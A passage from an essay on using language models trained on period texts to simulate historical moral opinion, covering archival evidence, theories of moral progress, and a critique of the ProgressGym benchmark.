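Participants most likely replaced a vague, favourable impression of the past with a more specific and less favourable one, based on a few subjects. The new impression may well be more accurate on those subjects. Researchers could check this by asking participants, before and after the session, what share of Americans in 1936 approved of a married woman working when her husband could support her. If the typical estimate moved closer to 18 percent, the session would have corrected a belief about past morals.

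### Records from before the polls

For earlier periods, researchers have to use records that people made for other purposes. Petitions are the closest of these to a count of opinion. In 1788 more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade, while Liverpool, whose merchants profited from the trade, sent petitions in its defence. Petitions show what people were willing to sign in public, often after a neighbour or employer had asked them. A researcher can check whether simulated Manchester residents oppose the slave trade more than simulated Liverpool residents do.

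Court verdicts show what people did when their decision had consequences. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and London juries often valued obviously expensive goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. After Parliament raised the limit to £5 in 1827, campaigners against the death penalty reported that juries had begun to value goods at £4 19s. A researcher could give simulated jurors the facts of such a case under each law and see whether their valuations change with the limit. However, the verdicts reflect only the views of men with enough property to serve on juries, and some of the leniency may have come from doubts about the evidence. The model also must not have been trained on these trials, and TypewriterLM's training text includes many from the Old Bailey.

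Wills record moral choices about property. From 1782, for example, Virginia let slaveholders free people by will, so historians can count how many did so in a given county and decade. These counts measure willingness to act, but the cost fell mainly on the heirs. An owner who disapproved of slavery might also have been too deeply in debt to free anyone. Wills are most informative about people with property to leave, and in England few married women could make a will without their husband's consent until 1882.

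Conduct books are better evidence of reasons and concepts than of how many people held a view. They contain the advice that authors thought proper and publishers expected to sell, which on Poibeau's validity ladder supports a claim about public discourse but not about a population. If many books repeat the same warning, some readers were probably ignoring it. A model that reproduces the warning has learned the advice, but researchers would need diaries or court cases to find out how many people followed it.

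Public votes are rarer, but they come closest to a poll. In 1915 the men of New York State voted against giving women the vote, and in 1917 they voted in favour of it. TypewriterLM and the earliest version of Ranke-4B have cutoffs of 1913, so a researcher could ask each model to simulate the state's male voters and compare its answers with the 1915 result in each county. The 1917 vote would be a less fair test, because the models' training data would not show how another two years of campaigning and the country's entry into the war had affected opinion.

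## Uses in research on moral progress

Moral change is any difference between the moral outlooks or practices of two periods, and moral progress is change for the better. In the 1780s British ships carried tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year, and by 1838 slavery had ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Historians can establish that change from records. To call it progress, they also need a standard of value, such as the freedom or welfare of the people affected, which they cannot get from an archive or a language model.

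Utrecht University's *The Progress Talks*, an online forum for researchers, asked whether changes such as the spread of democracy and gay rights count as progress, and by what criteria. The easiest standard to reach for is one's own values, but it makes almost any history look like progress. Suppose a society's values drift at random, each one moving up or down a little every year. Then

average squared difference from today = σ² × years ago

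where σ² is the variance of one year's drift. The values of 1626 would typically lie twice as far from today's as those of 1926, because √(400 ÷ 100) = 2. People now would look back on four centuries of approach to their own opinions, and so would people at the end of any other random path.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the real record looks nothing like drift. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his argument that attitudes on nine issues, including war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage, have moved in a liberal direction in virtually every country. If the nine had drifted independently, the chance of all of them moving that way would be 1 in 512. But they are not independent, because someone who turned against slavery also had reasons to doubt colonial rule, and a common cause such as growing wealth could have shifted all nine without making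 the later views correct. The pattern is decent evidence against pure drift, but it doesn't provide the missing standard.

### Four accounts of how progress happens

Philosophers disagree about what produces moral progress, although most start from the abolition of slavery. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on inclusiveness, the process by which people come to treat strangers, other races or animals as mattering morally. They combine the history of abolition and human rights with evolutionary and psychological research. They argue that people evolved to turn hostile to outsiders when they sense threats such as disease or raiding, and to be more open when they feel safe. Inclusive morality therefore spreads where institutions keep people secure, and it can shrink when that security fails.

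Michele Moody-Adams argued in "The Idea of Moral Progress" (1999) that progress mostly deepens people's grasp of moral concepts they already have. She drew her evidence from reformers and, in *Making Space for Justice* (2022), from social movements such as the American civil rights movement, which asked white Americans to see what their own ideals of justice required.

Elizabeth Anderson is more doubtful about the power of argument. In her 2014 lecture on British abolition, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, she argues that people with power over others tend to reason in their own favour, so it took petitions, boycotts and the resistance of enslaved people to make them take other people's claims seriously. Emancipation then served as an "experiment in living" whose results people could compare with each side's predictions.

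Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) treats ethics as a technology that people invented to repair failures of altruism, in which one person ignores what another wants or needs. In his view, progress means solving such problems, with no final goal to approach. Kitcher reconstructs the earliest stages from anthropology and research on primates. For later stages, he uses sources such as the journal of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who opposed slavery. *Moral Progress* (2021) adds the examples of wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love.

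A simulation built from texts suits Moody-Adams's theory best, because so much of her evidence is argument about concepts. It is much less useful for Buchanan and Powell's theory, which requires records of disease, war and wages, or for Anderson's, which deals with actions such as boycotts that work by costing people money.

### Measuring moral change

Researchers can already measure some moral change by counting words. In *Twentieth Century Morality* (2019), Melissa Wheeler, Melanie McGrath and Nick Haslam tracked 304 moral terms through the English-language books in Google's collection from 1900 to 2007. Words for morality in general, such as "good" and "evil", and words about purity fell steeply until about 1980 and then recovered. Words about harm and care rose sharply after 1980, while words about authority peaked around the late 1960s. These trends don't fit a simple story of decline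 or growing individualism.

Such counts measure how often writers used a word, not what they approved of. They also depend on which books make up the collection. Suppose sermons supply 10 percent of the words printed in 1900 and 2 percent in 1980, and "sin" appears once per 1,000 words in sermons and once per 100,000 elsewhere. Its overall frequency is then

1900: 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 1 = 10.9 per 100,000 words

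1980: 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 3.0 per 100,000 words

The word's frequency has fallen by almost three-quarters, although no one, including preachers, changed how they wrote. This is a real risk with Google's English books, because Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds showed in 2015 that scientific writing makes up a growing share of them over the twentieth century.

Newer studies use more carefully chosen documents, which language models read. Göttlich and colleagues describe several from their Zurich workshop. Cummins and Noble extract religious language and economic information from British wills of 1300 to 1850, and try to separate sincere religion from nominal religion. The distinction matters because scribes often wrote the pious opening of a will to a formula, whereas a bequest to the poor cost the heirs money. Ash and Xue classify proverbs to track how much people valued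 hard work, individualism and innovation during British industrialisation. Chen, Duffy and Weigand trace separate meanings of "race" in British scientific writing, so they don't have to assume the word always meant what it means now.

In all of these studies the model reads documents that people wrote at the time, so a sceptical historian can check the original will or proverb. A simulation would add answers to questions the documents never address in comparable form. For example, a researcher could ask versions of Ranke-4B with different cutoffs the same question about divorce and plot the results. The plot would be informative only if the verdicts and the spread of opinion were right at each date, or at least wrong by a constant amount, so that the error cancelled in comparisons between dates.

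The evidence so far is discouraging. When Saha and colleagues asked present-day models about surveys from before and after a shift in opinion, the models rarely matched both years. There is no comparable result for period-trained models, and a single striking output can't substitute for one. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports giving two of its Polish models a period heading on "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock antisemitic figure of the time. The larger one wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model produced a birth notice. The paper concludes only that the prejudice can be elicited, since the heading named the topic. A historian who wants to learn how common the prejudice was in the Polish press would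 do better to count newspaper columns.

Direct counts are currently the better tool for measurement. A simulation could still help by suggesting period phrases for researchers to count in the sources.

### Explaining a change: the New Woman novels

Novels about independent women sold widely in the 1890s. In Sarah Grand's *The Heavenly Twins* (1893), one heroine refuses to live as a wife with a husband whose sexual past she has discovered, and another woman dies of the syphilis she caught from hers. The experiment that Underwood and colleagues proposed, tuning models with and without such books, would measure a difference in the models' behaviour, for example

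effect = P(criticises marriage | with the novels) − P(criticises marriage | without them)

Only language models let a historian remove a set of books and run the same process again. But the base model must not have been trained on the novels being removed. *The Heavenly Twins* is free online, so a present-day model's pretraining data probably included it, and leaving it out of the fine-tuning would not remove its influence. A clean experiment therefore requires training a model from scratch.

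Removing a hundred novels from the training data might change a model less than retraining it with a different random start. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-1914 on 26.5 billion tokens, and a hundred novels of about 130,000 tokens each would make up 0.05 percent of that. A researcher would therefore need to train several copies of the model with the novels and several without them. To measure the effect of removing any hundred novels, the researcher would also need several copies that lacked a hundred others from the same years. Ten copies of each of the three versions would cost about $43,200 at GPT-1914's price. Training on a smaller collection would make the novels' effect larger, but the size of the effect would then depend on the collection size the researcher chose.

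If the experiment works and the models without the novels produce less criticism of marriage, this would show that the period's novels contain patterns that shift a model's predictions about marriage and that the remaining texts don't fully supply. Comparing the two versions might also identify which ideas the novels contributed, if the reasons in their output differed.

Comparing models trained with and without the New Woman novels would not show that the novels changed their readers. A book's influence on a model depends on its length and on how many copies are in the training data, while its influence in its own time depended on how readers reacted, and some rejected it. The collection without the novels would also still contain reviews, parodies and later fiction that responded to them, so it doesn't represent a world in which nobody wrote them. And the novels may have followed opinion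 as much as led it. In 1888, after Mona Caird published an essay attacking marriage, the Daily Telegraph asked its readers whether marriage was a failure and received about 27,000 letters. Many of the best-known New Woman novels came out after that.

Evidence about past readers has to come from records of what they read and thought. The public library in Muncie, Indiana, kept records of who borrowed which book between 1891 and 1902, and historians have turned them into a database. Diaries and letters sometimes record what a borrower thought. A historian could use a simulation to decide which ideas to look for in those diaries.

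Research on moral progress depends more on the reasons and concepts in a simulated outlook than on its percentages, and new arguments have to change simulated verdicts in much the same way they changed real people's. The 70 modern survey experiments that Michael Varnum cited offer some hope, because simulated and real people responded similarly to different versions of a text. But reading a three-volume novel in 1893 and talking about it for a month is a much larger intervention than anything in a survey. Underwood and colleagues proposed this use as something AI could do "in principle", and nobody seems to have published a result.

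### Whether people could have known better

If a slaveholder could not have seen that slavery was wrong, many people would blame him less. Moody-Adams rejected that excuse in "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994). Affected ignorance means choosing not to know what one can and should know. She argues that people can usually question their culture's practices but avoid doing so, and often profit from avoiding it. A slaveholder in ancient Greece knew well enough what enslavement meant, since he dreaded it for himself.

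In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams asked when it makes sense to judge another outlook, and distinguished real from notional confrontations between ways of life. A confrontation is real if people could actually live by the other outlook without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. Nobody today can take up the life of a Bronze Age chief, so that confrontation is notional, and Williams thought that calling the chief's outlook right or wrong has little point. He called this the "relativism of distance", but allowed that judgments about justice might apply further into the past than others. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he added that most Greeks thought slavery was necessary rather than just, and so hardly considered its justice.

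The two views disagree less about the American South. By 1836 New York had freed its slaves and Parliament had voted to end slavery in most of the British empire, so a South Carolina planter faced a real alternative in Williams's sense. A researcher might simulate such a planter and show him arguments of the day, such as Angelina Grimké's *Appeal to the Christian Women of the South*, published that year. Grimké, who had grown up in a slaveholding family in Charleston, asked her readers whether they would let their own children be enslaved, and if not, why it was not wrong to enslave others. The simulated planter could answer with arguments that real planters used, for example that the patriarchs of the Bible held slaves or that abolition would bring ruin.

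Suppose the planter calls slavery wrong in 10 percent of his replies before reading Grimké and in 45 percent afterwards. The first check is to give him an equally confident text with a bad argument. If that moves him to 40 percent, the content of Grimké's argument accounts for at most 5 points, and the rest is deference. The Effective Altruism Forum post *do language models have consistent moral views* reports that today's models changed their answers only in certain scenarios and for certain kinds of argument, which suggests something more structured than giving in to pressure. But the post acknowledges that a changed answer may just be a reaction to confident language.

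Training a model to argue better doesn't solve the problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments, using public-domain books as training text. The model committed to verdicts more readily and changed them less when the researchers reordered the material. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. A researcher who checked only for consistency would have thought the model had improved. The same training taught it to argue for any assigned ethical framework in the same confident tone, so a simulated planter built on it could defend or renounce slavery equally fluently.

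Even a planter who responded only to good arguments would leave the historical question open:

1. Whether a person could have seen that a practice was wrong depends on that person's abilities, interests, upbringing and company.
2. A model's response to an argument depends on its training text, its post-training and its prompt.
3. A change in the model's answer shows what a real planter could have seen only if the second set of causes works like the first.
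4. Nobody has evidence that it does.

A defender of simulation should challenge the third step. A model trained on enough planters' letters might have learned how planters responded to objections, much as a good biographer does. But most of those letters come from people who were not persuaded, or who would never have admitted it if they were. The model's output could therefore reject Grimké's arguments because the record is one-sided, which would not show that planters were unable to understand her.

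Affected ignorance depends on what people want to know. The planter could leave the pamphlet unopened, but a model processes whatever the researcher puts in the prompt, and better training text would not remove this difference either. In July 1835 a crowd in Charleston took antislavery mail from the post office and burned it, and from 1836 the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. People who believed there was nothing to answer would hardly have needed to do either. Actions like these are far better evidence for Moody-Adams's view than any simulated change of heart. So are converts such as John Newton, who had been a slave-ship captain before he wrote against the trade, and Grimké, who had lived on the labour of enslaved people. A critic could reply that Grimké formed her views with the help of Philadelphia Quakers, but that only makes the point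 about company more precise.

Research on moral progress needs a simulation that reproduces the right reasons and concepts without any later knowledge. A model trained on accounts of the Civil War has already been given the outcome of the argument over slavery. Even TimeCapsule, one of the English models with the earliest cutoffs, was trained on text up to 1875, ten years after the United States abolished slavery. For now, the sensible use of such models is as a search aid. A model can suggest objections to slavery that a planter might have encountered, and historians can check whether he did.

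Research that uses period-trained models to study moral reflection has so far examined people alive today. In the experiment that tested whether talking to Talkie weakens belief in moral decline, participants who talked to it also reported substantially more reflection than those who talked to a present-day model. *Time Machine Experiments* sets four conditions for such work. The training text has to support the interpretation, the cutoff has to hold in the whole system participants use, their experience has to come from the model and not from the design of the task, and the comparison has to isolate the cause. A simulated planter may well help students think about their own blind spots even if he is not very accurate.

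### ProgressGym and the prediction of progress

The most ambitious use is to predict from history how morality will change. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym because they worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn today's values, reinforce them in their users, and then learn from those users again, so that mistaken beliefs could become permanent. They propose "progress alignment", training AI systems to follow or anticipate moral progress instead of holding to present opinion.

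The published version describes 1,829,154 documents, almost all in English, from four sources. The last column follows from its document counts and average lengths.

| Source | Documents | Years covered | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law (legal and government texts, founders' letters) | 1,752,484 | 1710–2022 | 68.6% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 1473–1865 | 18.0% |
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 1770–2010 | 10.8% |
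| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 1221–2011 | 2.5% |

Only Project Gutenberg covers the years before 1473, and its early dates can be misleading. One sample document dated 1269 is *The Lady Poverty*, an allegory about St Francis, but the text is an English translation made around 1900. The thirteenth-century model therefore learned some of its medieval piety from a translator writing about 600 years later.

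The cleaning brought in more modern language. Qiu and colleagues instructed Mistral-7B, a small present-day model, to correct scanning errors, remove editors' notes and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. One sample from 1491 now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". It appears to come from a treatise on how to die well, printed by William Caxton, which opens "When any of likelihood shall die", meaning anyone who seems likely to. The mistake is small, but a historian studying moral concepts needs the original words that this step replaced.

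Before training any models, the team measured the texts directly. GPT-4 rated samples for religion, democracy, liberalism, expectation of progress and avoidance of uncertainty, and a statistical model predicted ratings for the rest. Ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and dropped after the seventeenth, which the team connects with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. However, the legal texts begin in 1710 and make up most of the collection, so some of the drop may only reflect court papers replacing sermons. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias. For liberalism in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the statistical model predicted the ratings less accurately than a constant guess would have, perhaps because texts from that period contain little that corresponds to the concept.

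The team then used its Llama 3 models, each tuned on one century's texts, as "human proxies", stand-ins for the people of nine centuries. The researchers measured each model's values by asking it 5,104 questions and summarising the answers in 19 numbers. Ten concern rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", five concern values such as loyalty and purity, and four concern whole worldviews, from traditional to "post-modern". GPT-4 had screened the questions for references to particular times, but one published example asks what a university student who has missed a graded assignment should do, a question poorly suited to a model of the 13th century.

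### Three tasks and their scores

ProgressGym sets three tasks for methods of training an AI system. In PG-Follow, the system receives the preferences of each century's human proxy in turn and has to match them. In PG-Predict, it receives the same preferences but scores higher for resembling later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the system also influences the human proxy, which is retrained on the system's answers as well as on the next century's.

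All three tasks use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of values point the same way. The formula for PG-Predict is

score = Σₙ Σₘ max over k ≥ m of similarity(system at step n, century k)

For each step, the formula takes the system's highest similarity to any century, then to any century but the first, and so on, and adds up the results. With three centuries, a system with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, while one with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The second system scores higher only because the century it most resembles came last.

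Qiu and colleagues tried two families of methods. "Lifelong" methods retrain the system on each century's current preferences. "Extrapolative" methods extend the trend and train on the forecast. If people preferred the first of two answers in one century (−1) and the second answer in the next (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the century after, so the system trains on the new preference three times over. A second-order method fits a curve instead, and the team used it to look two centuries ahead. The researchers combined each method with two standard ways of training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to score answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate model. These are the DPO scores when each century's training built on the last:

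| Method | PG-Follow (maximum 8) | PG-Predict (maximum 45) | PG-Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolative, straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolative, second order | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The method that made no forecast did best on the prediction task. This would be expected if values drifted at random, since the best forecast of a random walk is its present position, or if nine data points were too few to reveal a trend. With RLHF, however, the second-order method did best on both PG-Follow and PG-Predict, while both extrapolative methods damaged the model so badly on PG-Coevolve that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

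The scores are hard to interpret for another reason. The 19 numbers add up probabilities, so none of them can be negative, and cosine similarity between such lists tends to be high whatever they contain. Take two values on which one society leans 0.6 and 0.4 and another leans 0.4 and 0.6. Their similarity is

(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92

A system that leaned the opposite way from its society at all eight steps would then score 7.4 on PG-Follow, more than any method achieved. The example is invented, but it shows why the benchmark should also report a score for an unmodified Llama 3, which the published results don't include.

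### What Llama 3 already knew

ProgressGym tests whether a system can predict the moral preferences of the nineteenth century from those of the eighteenth. The system is a version of Llama 3, which was trained on text about abolition, women's suffrage and later history. The human proxies come from the same model. Temporal leakage therefore affects both the predictions and the answers they are scored against, and a good score could come from memory as easily as from understanding how morals change.

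The models' common origin could also make the centuries look too similar. Qiu and colleagues found that the proxies differed little in their moral foundations, the values concerning harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. That may be true, but nine copies of one modern model would also agree on those questions if the historical training had barely changed them. The sample answers fit this second explanation. For example, when asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the King to be appointed by God, although a subject of Henry III would have had no need to generalize about monarchies.

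The team accepts much of this. Its paper reports that the proxies reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and lists the effectiveness of "value injection" as a problem for later work. The team also trained a second set of models and compared them with an ordinary Llama 3 as a control. A better-trained Llama would imitate a medieval speaker more convincingly, but it would still have been trained on later history, so the forecasting test would keep its main flaw.

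*Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk about models trained only on data up to a chosen date, describes a cleaner design. Researchers can test a forecasting method on a model trained only up to 2019 and check the forecasts against later events. The same logic would apply to a model trained only up to 1913, but nobody has yet built such a model for each of nine centuries, and the medieval ones could not be built at any useful size.

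### Is the path of history the path of progress?

A critic can accept all of ProgressGym's engineering and still object that it treats historical change as moral improvement. Its score for PG-Predict rewards resemblance to later centuries, and the paper calls that score a "measure of progress". English colonists built up plantation slavery during the seventeenth century, so a system trained on the sixteenth century would have gained points for predicting the growing acceptance of slavery.

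Qiu and colleagues reply that their approach is strictly value-neutral and assumes no direction of progress. They present the three tasks as starting points and invite other researchers to write different ones. The reply works if the aim is to predict moral change, but it doesn't justify the word "progress", because a neutral method can't rank abolition above the growth of plantation slavery. They seem aware of this gap. In their conference slides, they write that the system should maximise some measure of moral progress and then ask, "but what exactly?"

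Qiu, the project's leader, took a less neutral position in a funding application, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, which says that human values have undergone "huge, continual progress over the past millennium". The view is respectable, and Huemer would agree with it, but it needs a standard of value and an argument. *token and taboo*, a LessWrong post that uses taboos to test models' moral reasoning, handles the same difficulty more simply. When a reader asked how certain taboos fitted with the idea of progress, its author replied that the post assumes moral progress exists and that readers could take its argument as conditional.

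Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new concepts are a further obstacle to their approach. Extrapolation can extend a trend in the answers to a fixed list of questions, but it can't add a question to the list. For example, American feminists began to use the term "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s, and extrapolating from the survey answers of earlier decades would not have produced it. The team thinks that new concepts have been a primary force in moral progress. Moody-Adams would probably say that the women who named harassment were showing what fairness had meant all along. If she is right, a model with a deep grasp of old concepts might get further than the team fears. The team suggests having AI systems help with moral philosophy, alongside the historical data.

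The follow-up work has shifted from history to lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population settling into confident false beliefs through feedback. In its mathematical model, the feedback loop and too much trust in the AI cause lock-in, and in its simulations, human views become less varied before lock-in occurs. It also found drops in the variety of concepts in a large set of real chatbot conversations, which coincided with the release of new model versions and partly support the hypothesis. These results make the original worry more credible, but the work uses no simulated past, so it gives historians no new evidence about such simulations. ProgressGym's models and data remain free to download, and Qiu and colleagues describe parts of its public leaderboard as under construction.

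*value forecasting*, an undated draft, proposes the more modest project of estimating probability distributions over future values without judging which of them are correct. Period-trained models would allow a fair test of such forecasts. Researchers could ask a model whose training data ends in 1930 what share of Americans would disapprove, in 1969, of a married woman working when her husband could support her. Published records of Gallup's 1936 poll put disapproval at either 82 or 72 percent. By 1969 it was 40 percent, so a forecast of no change from 1936 would have missed by 42 or 32 points. A model that regularly beat the no-change forecast on many questions, whether disapproval rose or fell, would have learned something about how morals change.
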